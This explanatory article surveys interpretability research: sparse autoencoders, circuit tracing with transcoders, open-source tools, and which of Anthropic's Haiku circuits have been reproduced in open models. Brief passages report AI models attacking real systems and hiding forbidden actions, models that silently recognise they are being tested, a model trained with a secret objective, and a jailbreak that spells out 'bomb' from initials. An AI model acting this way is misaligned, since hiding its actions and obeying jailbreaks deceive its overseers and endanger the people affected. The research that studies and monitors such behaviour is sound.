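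Simpler methods could find these flaws too. An ordinary linear probe also picked out wrongly labelled sentences. When Kantamneni and Engels ran their probe for ChatGPT's text over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile, it responded most strongly to punctuation. They tried this only after Nanda suggested it as a check. They still found the SAE considerably easier to use, because Neuronpedia already had labels and examples for its features. They also expect the simpler method to fail when the misleading cue is only the second or third most important thing in the probe, because a linear probe has a single direction that can't be broken into parts. They suggest that SAEs might do better in a test where people have to look for many such flaws in a short time.

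### Examining models with SAEs

SAEs can help find unknown concepts in models as well as in datasets. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. OpenAI's 2025 study of persona features investigated why, using an SAE to compare the model's activations before and after such training. Among the features that had changed, the researchers found one for a toxic persona. This feature controlled the behavior more strongly than any other, and its activity helped predict which models would misbehave. To train a probe for this persona, the researchers would first have had to suspect that it was involved.

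Other successes look weaker when compared with a good baseline. In a 2025 auditing game at Anthropic, investigators used SAEs, among other tools, to look for a secret objective that colleagues had trained into a model. Semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, was also a good baseline there. Marks and colleagues (2024) used SAE features to remove a gender bias from a classifier that guesses people's professions, but deleting gendered words also worked well on that task. Smith and colleagues also see promise in using SAEs to remove concepts from image generators and to suggest hypotheses about labelled text.

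An even simpler method is to read the neurons themselves. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons in current models make sense without an SAE. The main example is an image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. When a model of the same size is trained on the same data with a later, improved architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, calls the claim a working hypothesis. It conflicts with Anthropic's 2023 blind ratings, but those covered only a one-layer language model. Blind ratings of neurons and SAE features from the same large model would be a fairer test.

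### Where the two companies stand now

Google DeepMind went further in December 2025, the same month it announced Gemma Scope 2. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, its interpretability team described a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now picks problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on tasks with a clear result, whether or not the method counts as mechanistic interpretability. Nanda's talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites an influential example, Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 can tell that someone is testing it.

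Anthropic kept working on SAEs for longer. In June 2026 it published early work on a new SAE variant by members of its fellows program, who called SAEs a valuable tool. But its priorities were changing too. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it had turned to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction.

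Lindsey's first reason is urgency. Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading its written reasoning may reveal less. The second reason is that explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going well. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

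*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one tool of this kind. Kantamneni, one of the paper's three lead authors, also led the study of 113 datasets. A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the language model. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second has to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

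Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than the baselines. The tool is still trained for reconstruction, however, and a fluent description can be wrong, so Anthropic confirmed its case studies by other methods. It also released the training code and trained versions for popular open models, which lets outsiders compare the tool with linear probes and other simple methods.

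## How does circuit tracing work, and who rebuilt it outside Anthropic?

An SAE can show which concepts are active in a model, but not how the model gets from one concept to the next. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on circuit tracing, a method for finding those steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) set out the method and tried it on an 18-layer research model. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each prompt the method produces an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. Neither model is public, but the method drew partly on outside research, and several groups soon ran versions of it on open models.

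### Transcoders in place of MLP layers

Tracing a path between SAE features through an MLP layer is awkward. Suppose a feature for Polish surnames is active before the layer and another feature is active after it. Switching off the surname feature can show that the later feature depends on it for this input. To learn how the two are connected in general, a researcher would have to follow the effect through a very large number of neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function.

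A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the MLP layer. Like an SAE, it has an encoder, a decoder and only a few features active at a time, but it predicts the layer's output from the layer's input. The connection between two transcoder features then depends only on the direction one writes and the direction the other reads, which combine into a single number.

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) covers one MLP layer. Anthropic mainly used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones:

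a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the prediction of the MLP layer's output y_ℓ. Training minimises the squared error between ŷ_ℓ and y_ℓ, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

λ · (sum over all features of tanh(c · ‖d_i‖ · a_i))

where ‖d_i‖ is the length of everything feature i writes, and λ and c are constants. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so making a strong feature stronger costs almost nothing. The penalty therefore comes close to counting the active features and causes much less shrinkage than an L1 penalty.

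CLT features can write to many layers, which makes the graphs simpler. In many models the residual stream vector grows longer from layer to layer, so older information fades unless the model keeps amplifying it. PLTs need a separate feature for each layer that amplifies it, while a CLT can cover all those layers with one feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph had a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. But a CLT can skip steps that the model takes.

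Ameisen and colleagues say the rest of the method also works with PLTs or plain neurons. In their tests, CLTs beat PLTs on interpretability and reconstruction, and both did much better than neurons with weak activations removed. However, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

### From transcoders to a graph

The researchers first build a replacement model by substituting the CLT's predictions for all the MLP outputs. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, since the team kept only those the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Still, a model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to it, and small errors in early layers add up in later ones.

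For any one prompt, the researchers can remove the disagreement. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP output and the CLT's prediction, and add these differences back as constants, called error terms. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. Attention patterns are the weights that determine how much each token takes from each earlier token, and normalisation denominators are the numbers the model divides activations by to control their scale.

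The result is a local replacement model, whose output on this prompt exactly matches the original model's. The replacement is built to guarantee this match, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to an approximation of a curve that is exact at one point and drifts away from the curve elsewhere.

After the freezing, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. The effect of a source feature s on a target t is therefore its strength times a fixed weight:

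A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

The weight adds up every route from the source to the target, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads (the separate units that do the copying in each attention layer). For two CLT features it is

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓ · J_ℓ · e_t

where d_s,ℓ is the direction that s writes at layer ℓ, e_t is the encoder direction of t, and J_ℓ is the linear map that carries activations from layer ℓ to the target. The sum runs over the layers from the source up to the one just before the target. One backward pass through the frozen model gives all the incoming edges of a target.

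The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. The weights of a feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the direct effects these edges represent are exact only if the attention patterns and normalization denominators stay fixed.

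### A small graph with numbers

Suppose a model has to complete "The opposite of hot is" with "cold". An "opposite" feature has strength 4 on the word "opposite", and a "hot" feature has strength 2 on the word "hot". A "say cold" feature on the last token has a threshold of 1.

In two dimensions, let the "opposite" feature write the direction (1, 0) and the "hot" feature (0, 1), and let the encoder direction of "say cold" be (1, 2). A single attention head copies what the two features write to the last token, with an attention weight of 0.25 on "opposite" and 0.5 on "hot". The weight from "opposite" to "say cold" is then 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, and the weight from "hot" is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The table adds made-up error terms and output weights and leaves out the token nodes:

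| From | To | Strength × weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Opposite" | "Say cold" | 4 × 0.25 | 1 |
| "Hot" | "Say cold" | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| Error term | "Say cold" | | 0.5 |
| "Say cold" | Score of "cold" | 3.5 × 2 | 7 |
| "Hot" | Score of "cold" | 2 × 0.5 | 1 |
| Error term | Score of "cold" | | 2 |

The input to "say cold" is 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5. This is above the threshold, so the feature's strength is 3.5, and the score of "cold" is 7 + 1 + 2 = 10.

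To find the influence of each node on the answer, the method ignores signs and divides each node's incoming edges by their total. The output receives 0.7 of its input from "say cold", 0.1 directly from "hot" and 0.2 from the error term. "Say cold" receives two sevenths of its input from "opposite", four sevenths from "hot" and one seventh from its error term. Multiplying along each path and adding up the paths gives these influences:

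- "Hot": 0.1 + 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.5
- "Opposite": 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.2
- Error terms: 0.2 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.3

For a graph with thousands of nodes, a computer does the same with a matrix M of the scaled edges. The influence summed over paths of every length is M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I. The replacement score is the share of influence that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of to error terms. It would be 0.7 here if the two input features depended only on the tokens.

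### Pruning, grouping and testing

A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. By default, the pruning step keeps the most influential nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. For one prompt about an acronym, the default left 55 nodes, while a 95% cut-off left 236.

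A person then labels the remaining features and combines those with the same role into a supernode. In a prompt that ends in an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features fired on different forms of the word "digital". Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three as one. They tried to automate this grouping, but no method was good enough, so two people could draw different diagrams from the same graph.

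The graph is still a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to change some features in that model and see whether the effects match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues often reversed a feature's strength, because setting it to zero seldom changed the output much. In the example, reversing "opposite" lowers the input to "say cold" to 1.5 and the score of "cold" to 6. Reversing "hot" pushes "say cold" below its threshold, and the score of "cold" falls to 1.

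Some of these effects follow from the arithmetic. With attention frozen, changing "hot" will almost certainly change "say cold", because the graph's edge already measures that linear effect. The informative prediction is about later effects, such as the effect of "say cold" on the output.

Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on a later one in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. This supports using the graphs as a rough guide. For the case studies, though, the team usually changed whole supernodes at once and reported results for the range of layers with the largest effect, which makes a successful test more likely. Predictions were also much less accurate many layers after the change.

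### What frozen attention leaves out

The graph takes the attention pattern as given, so it can show that information moved from "hot" to the last token but not why the model attended to "hot".

Suppose the model attends to "hot" because of the word "opposite", and that without it the attention weight on "hot" would drop from 0.5 to 0.1. According to the graph, removing the "opposite" feature should lower the score of "cold" from 10 to 8. In the real model, the edges from "hot" would also shrink to a fifth of their size. The input to "say cold" would be 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, which is below the threshold, and the score would fall to 2.2. The graph would therefore leave out most of the feature's effect. Anthropic's intervention experiments would not have shown it either, because the team kept attention patterns fixed.

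The same problem occurs with real prompts. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again, a model can predict "Sally" by finding the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". Haiku's graph shows only that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared before. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the token "B" but omits how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

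Anthropic published an extension of circuit tracing to attention later in 2025, but nobody had reproduced it on an open model by August of that year. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to the image generator FLUX.1, still freezes attention for each prompt.

Error terms can also prevent researchers from tracing a behavior to its cause. This happened when Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The graphs also omit inactive features, although a model sometimes gives an answer because something has switched a feature off.

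### The outside roots of the method

Outside researchers had connected features into circuits before Anthropic's papers. Cunningham and colleagues did so in 2023 by switching off active features one at a time, which takes a separate run of the model for each. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, first released in 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues used gradients to estimate the effects of switching off SAE features much faster, and studied grammatical agreement and gender bias. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) write in *circuit-tracer* that such estimates are less accurate than the effects computed with transcoders. Marks's method also required a dataset and a measure of success for each task, whereas an attribution graph needs only one prompt.

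Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda contributed the part closest to Anthropic's method in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion weights and found them at least as good as SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. They also showed that a connection between two features splits into a fixed part and a part that depends on the input. In the example above, the weight of 2 from "say cold" to the output is fixed, while the feature's strength of 3.5 depends on the input.

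Their main aim was to use the fixed part to describe how a circuit behaves in general. Anthropic tried this too, but usually found the fixed weights hard to interpret. Because millions of features share one residual stream, many pairs have large weights between them even though they never fire together. Anthropic's papers therefore concentrate on single prompts. A graph can show how a model added 36 and 59, but a researcher who wants to know the model's general procedure for addition has to compare many graphs.

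Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs use essentially the same core logic as those of Dunefsky and colleagues. Ameisen's team added cross-layer features, error nodes, a pruning method that uses the whole graph, and better tools for viewing it. So a central part of the method had been public, with code, for nine months before Anthropic's papers appeared.

### circuit-tracer and its web interface

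Anthropic's March papers came with advice on training CLTs, pseudocode for pruning and code for displaying graphs, but no code for computing them. On May 29, Anthropic announced circuit-tracer, a library that computes the graphs, in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it in the Anthropic Fellows programme, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built the web interface.

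The library computes a graph from a prompt, prunes it, displays it and lets the user change features. It doesn't train transcoders, so it works only with models that already have them. It first supported Gemma 2 2B, using Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders, and Llama 3.2 1B. Version 0.2, released that August, added support for CLTs. By November, PLTs were also available for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Earlier open tools had handled models with up to 2 billion parameters.

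The library runs on modest hardware because it keeps most of the transcoder weights on disk until they are used. Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 gigabytes for larger models. Google's Colab service offers a GPU sufficient for Gemma 2 2B for free. Another developer has published a copy of the code on PyPI as *circuit-tracer*, and its page also lists a CLT for OpenAI's open GPT-OSS 20B and PLTs for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion weights.

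Neuronpedia users can type in a prompt and get a graph within seconds. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, reported almost 5,000 graphs after two weeks. The site also hosts Anthropic's Haiku graphs and accepts graphs from other software, including some from Goodfire and EleutherAI. In August 2025 it added Qwen3 4B and let users steer Gemma's features from the graph, though prompts could be no longer than 64 tokens.

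### Code from EleutherAI, Goodfire and CLT-Forge

EleutherAI wrote a library called Attribute for computing graphs and another called clt-training for training CLTs, meant for groups with few GPUs. Storing the activations from every layer of a Llama model with 1 billion weights would take more than 130 terabytes for a billion tokens, so clt-training computes activations as it needs them. It therefore can't shuffle the training tokens, and Anthropic had found shuffling important. In later tests by several groups, the lack of shuffling made training less stable but hardly affected the final result. EleutherAI tested its code with 524,288 features on four mid-range A40 GPUs. It considers 1 to 2 billion weights the relevant model size for open research.

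Goodfire wrote its own code to build and prune the graph, following Anthropic's description, and used Anthropic's code only to display the result. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a CLT for GPT-2 Small with 49,152 features in each of 12 layers, trained on 100 million tokens. Its replacement model predicted the right token 59% of the time. Goodfire considers this consistent with Anthropic's results, but the two figures are only loosely comparable, because Anthropic's 50% came from prompts without the easy cases and Goodfire doesn't describe its test prompts. Goodfire chose GPT-2 because other researchers had already worked out how it compares years, so the company had a known mechanism to look for.

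In March 2026 a group led from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the University of Toronto released a library that covers the whole process from training to display. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) used it to train CLTs on eight H100 GPUs, which took 5 hours for GPT-2 and 17.5 hours for Llama 3.2 1B. Compression cut the stored activations for Llama from about 20 terabytes to about 4.

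Most of a CLT's weights are in its decoders. With 16 layers, each layer's features need a decoder for their own layer and one for every later layer, which makes 16 + 15 + … + 1 = 136 decoders, plus 16 encoders. In the CLT for Llama, each of these 152 matrices has 65,536 × 2,048 entries, or about 134 million. The CLT therefore has about 20 billion weights, while the model it is used to explain has about 1 billion. PLTs with the same number of features would need only 32 such matrices.

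EleutherAI released its training code seven months before CLT-Forge, and the circuit-tracer developers had also already published a trained CLT for the same Llama model. Draye and colleagues still believe that CLT-Forge is the first open implementation to train a CLT for a model of this size. CLT-Forge adds a complete process in one place, including automatic labels for the features.

### Open CLTs compared with Anthropic's

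The CLTs that outsiders can use or train are still much smaller than those behind Anthropic's published results:

| Trained by | Model | Features in total | Active per token | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | About 16 billion |
| Anthropic | 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | About 3 billion |
| Authors of circuit-tracer | Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 and 2.5 million | Not given | Not given |
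| Authors of circuit-tracer | Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Goodfire | GPT-2 Small | 590,000 | 79 | 100 million |
| CLT-Forge | Llama 3.2 1B | 1.05 million | 22.5 | 307 million |
| CLT-Forge | GPT-2 | 295,000 | 10 | 209 million |

The largest open CLT whose total size is clear has a twelfth as many features as Anthropic's for Haiku. (The GPT-OSS set has "131k" in its name, which could be the number of features per layer or in total.) A smaller model probably needs fewer features, as Gao and colleagues found for SAEs, so a factor of twelve may overstate the disadvantage. Reconstruction quality looks similar. CLT-Forge's Llama CLT captures about 75% of the variance, and Anthropic reports a normalised error of 21.7% for Haiku. But a concept too rare to have its own feature in a dictionary of 1 million may have one in a dictionary of 30 million. In the smaller dictionary,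 it would end up in the error terms.

Money is one obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, and one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B about 3,800 hours. CLT-Forge's run on Llama used about 140 GPU-hours. A university group can afford the smaller runs, but the cost rises quickly with the size of the model and the dictionary.

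PLTs take less compute than CLTs, and outsiders have tested how much worse they perform. In August 2025 Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint report by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research. Four teams trained a total of eleven kinds of transcoder. On GPT-2, CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than PLTs with about the same number of weights, though the PLTs weren't dramatically worse. This agrees with Anthropic's finding on its private models and suggests that outsiders who work with PLTs aren't at a severe disadvantage.

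The teams also found that a better replacement model doesn't always give a better graph. They trained one set of transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's. The predictions improved, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

### How independent the tools are

Most of the people who rebuilt circuit tracing had help from those who invented it. Two of circuit-tracer's four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two wrote it while on an Anthropic programme. Neuronpedia describes its interface as a collaboration with the company. Lin (2025) writes in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that Anthropic spent significant time helping other organisations understand the method and implement it properly. Nanda and Tom McGrath of Goodfire commented on a draft of *Circuit Tracing*, and Hoagy Cunningham, who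 led the work on SAEs outside Anthropic in 2023, is one of its authors.

Goodfire's and EleutherAI's graph code is separate from Anthropic's, although both groups were in contact with the company. CLT-Forge is institutionally the most distant from Anthropic. Its authors list no Anthropic affiliation, and charities and German and Canadian public bodies funded them. But it uses circuit-tracer to compute graphs from its trained CLTs, so it provides independent evidence about training but not about the graph calculation.

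These projects are a weak test of whether someone could rebuild the method from the papers alone, because its inventors helped with them. That help is no reason to distrust the tools, since it prevents mistakes and anyone can read the code.

When separately written programs produce similar kinds of graphs, Anthropic's results are unlikely to be due to a bug in its code. The agreement also shows that the method doesn't depend on anything peculiar to Claude. It is weaker evidence that the graphs describe what happens inside a model. For a given model, prompt and set of transcoders, a formula determines the edges, so two correct programs will produce the same edges even if the transcoders misrepresent the model. All the programs also freeze attention, so their graphs leave out the same things.

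Comparing graphs of the same prompt from two separately trained sets of transcoders would be a better test. A step that appeared in both would be less likely to be an artifact of one training run. Gemma 2 2B already has public PLTs from Google DeepMind and two public CLTs from circuit-tracer's developers, so anyone with a 15-gigabyte GPU could try this. Outsiders can look at the Haiku graphs Anthropic chose to publish, but they can't compute new ones.

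## Which of the circuits reported in Claude have been found in open models?

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied circuit tracing to ten kinds of behavior in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gained a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published only successes. They presented each case as proof that a mechanism operates in some contexts, without claiming that it operates in others. Outside researchers may therefore fail to find the same circuit in another model even if the original report was right.

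| Case study | What Anthropic reported in Haiku | Result in open models |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step recall | Haiku gets from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin | Found in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B |
| Several languages | Shared features carry the meaning and others track the language | Partly found |
| Addition | One path estimates the sum and another finds its last digit | Partly found |
| Made-up answers | Features for familiar names switch off a default "can't answer" response | Features found, circuit not tested |
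| Rhyming poems | Haiku picks a rhyme before writing the line | Discussed in the next section |
| Medical diagnosis | Haiku represents a disease that the prompt doesn't name | No test in the studies below |
| Refusal | Features for particular dangers activate general "harmful request" features | No test in the studies below |
| Jailbreak | Haiku spells out "bomb" from initials and starts to explain how to make one | No test in the studies below |
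| Unfaithful reasoning | Haiku works backwards from an answer the user suggested | No test in the studies below |
| Hidden goals | Features reflect the secret goal of a specially trained model | No test in the studies below |

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In its graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capital cities. The Texas and "say a capital" features together lead to "Austin", and there is also a direct path from Dallas. When Anthropic's team suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When the team replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

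Hanna and colleagues repeated this on Gemma 2 2B with their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of 2.5 million features. Their graph also had Texas features between Dallas and Austin, and a graph for Oakland had California features in the same place. They then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10, in layers 16 to 21. The model's most likely next words changed as follows:

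| Next word | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | Not in the top five | 0.303 |
| San | Not in the top five | 0.112 |

The third word also fits, since "San" begins the names of several Californian cities. On Neuronpedia, Lin suppressed the two steps separately. Gemma answered "Texas" without the "capital" step, and "Albany", the capital of New York, without the Texas step. Like Claude's graph, Gemma's also has direct paths from Dallas to Austin, according to *The Circuits Research Landscape*, the joint report that Lindsey and colleagues from five organisations published in August 2025.

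Hanna's team consisted of Anthropic staff and fellows, so their result shows that the circuit exists in another model but not that an independent group would find it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), who work at the research lab Transluce and at Stanford University, come closer to an independent reproduction in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They traced the circuit in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B through the model's own neurons, with no transcoder. Their method picked out 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They chose 23 of these with informative labels and sorted them into six groups, which matched Claude's.

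Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering the group for the word "state" did not change the top answer. The researchers also built a set of 50 such questions and varied a single neuron, whose label describes the word "is" in text about state capitals. In most of the questions, this switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

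Arora and colleagues knew the groups reported in Claude before they sorted the neurons, so the match is less surprising. The labels are also less precise than the diagram suggests, since one of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. But the same steps have been found with different models, units and tracing methods, so they are unlikely to be an artifact of Anthropic's transcoders.

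### Swapping fifty states

These examples leave open how often such a swap works. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B. Their program runs each feature in a graph on a few related prompts, such as "A state in the United States is Texas", and groups features by the words they respond to or promote. For every pair of states, they suppressed the features of one and amplified those of the other. They compared the results with random features, matched in number and layer. They also tried three other kinds of two-step question:

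| Question | Pairs | Successful swaps | With random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The effect also doesn't come simply from changing influential features. With Austin as the target, the program's groups succeeded for 40 of the other 49 states and human-made groups for 38, while the most influential features in the graph, chosen without regard to meaning, succeeded for only six.

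Birardi and Paulo didn't freeze attention during the swaps, so the changes had to work in the ordinary model. They tried several strengths and up to seven combinations of features for each pair, and counted the pair as a success if any attempt worked, but they ran a similar search with the random features. A bigger limitation is that the combinations could include features for the target capital itself. Amplifying a feature that promotes "Sacramento" should produce "Sacramento" whether or not Gemma normally gets there through California. The 72.8% is good evidence that the labels predict what the features do. Measuring how often Gemma relies on the middle step would require counting only the swaps that changed state features alone.

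### Several languages

Lindsey and colleagues found that when Haiku names the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, it uses shared features for smallness and for opposites, and separate features for the language of the text. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs. The team could change each part separately, replacing "opposite" with "synonym", "small" with "hot", or one language with another.

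Researchers outside Anthropic have mainly tested whether models represent language separately from meaning. Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), which it continues with "baloncesto" ("basketball"). The attribution graph had separate features for basketball and for Spanish. When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their usual strength, Gemma continued in English but still wrote about basketball, specifically the Boston Celtics.

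This result agrees with Claude's circuit but is a weaker test than Anthropic's. The paper shows only one continuation with the change and one without. A model trained mostly on English might also fall back on English after many kinds of disturbance. Getting French output after replacing the Spanish features with French ones would rule out that explanation.

Some further evidence comes from the joint report, which includes a Gemma graph for a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit". Arora and colleagues also traced antonyms in several languages through Llama's neurons and describe the result as further support for their claims. CLT-Forge lists a multilingual analysis from 2025 among the few published applications of CLTs. The lead author of that analysis also worked on CLT-Forge.

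These tools cannot trace one link in Haiku's circuit because they freeze attention. The features for opposites seem to promote "large" partly by changing which words the model attends to.

### Addition

For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one path that estimates the sum as about 92 and another that computes the last digit, 5. The second path depends on features that act like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This feature also fires in text where no sum is written. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, founded in 1960, it helps predict the year 1995, because 36 + 1959 = 1995. When the team replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, Haiku's answer changed to 1998.

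The joint report questions whether models really add with a lookup table. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark had found evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add by rotation. On a clock with ten hours, for example, adding 9 to 6 means starting at 6 and moving forward nine hours to 5. A lookup table gives the same answers but has a separate entry for each pair of digits. Transcoders are trained to preserve information but not geometry, so a transcoder may "shatter" the clock into separate entries.

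If so, another transcoder trained on another model could produce the same lookup features for the same reason, and the agreement would prove little. The neuron study by Arora and colleagues also covers addition in Llama and avoids this problem because it uses no transcoder.

### A task with a known answer

Goodfire looked for GPT-2 Small's known mechanism for comparing years. When the model continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", it should predict a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had found neurons that together lower the scores of earlier years and raise those of later ones, for any starting year.

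Goodfire picked the features with the most influence on the ten most likely answers, then varied the starting year and recorded how each feature changed the score of every possible end year. Several features promoted later years and also fired before the larger numbers in ordinary text. One responded to a date in Roman numerals.

The details differed from the known mechanism. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" mainly promoted numbers above 60, whatever the starting year, so it favored 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Other features were extremely narrow. One affected the answer only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and another only when it was 11. Another feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. In ordinary text, it fires before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons".

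Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, measured each one in isolation, and reported no interventions. Averaging over many prompts might give clearer results. Still, Goodfire's comparison is the best available check against a known answer, and the CLT found relevant parts of the computation but divided it differently from the neurons. The joint report attributes the narrow features to the pressure for sparsity, which could also have produced the lookup features in Haiku's addition circuit.

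### The cases nobody has followed up

The joint report says that the open replications reproduced many of Anthropic's findings, but its own examples are mostly of other tasks, such as how Llama 3.2 1B decides where a clause ends in "Because the suspect changed the file". It also says that the behaviors found in small models are often less exciting than those found in Haiku.

Outside researchers studied the mechanism behind made-up answers before Anthropic did. Ferrando and colleagues used SAEs to find features for known and unknown names in open models, and showed that these features affect whether a model tries to answer. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed this in Haiku and added the circuit. In their account, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppress them. When the team activated the "known answer" features for an invented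 person, Haiku named a sport at random. But activating the "unknown name" features for Michael Jordan did not make it refuse, and most of the effects appeared only at unusually high steering strengths. The team concluded that it had found only part of the mechanism, which makes an outside test of the circuit especially useful.

In November 2025 Hanna and colleagues wrote that nobody had systematically studied refusal, jailbreaks or unfaithful reasoning with circuits. One obstacle is model size, since a model has to show a behavior before anyone can trace it. Another is the text used to train the transcoders. Anthropic found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining text, and both Goodfire and CLT-Forge trained their CLTs on web text. Failing to find Claude's refusal circuit with such a CLT would therefore be weak evidence that the model lacks it, unless someone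 also looked with a CLT trained on conversations, using a chat model.

### A model that takes images

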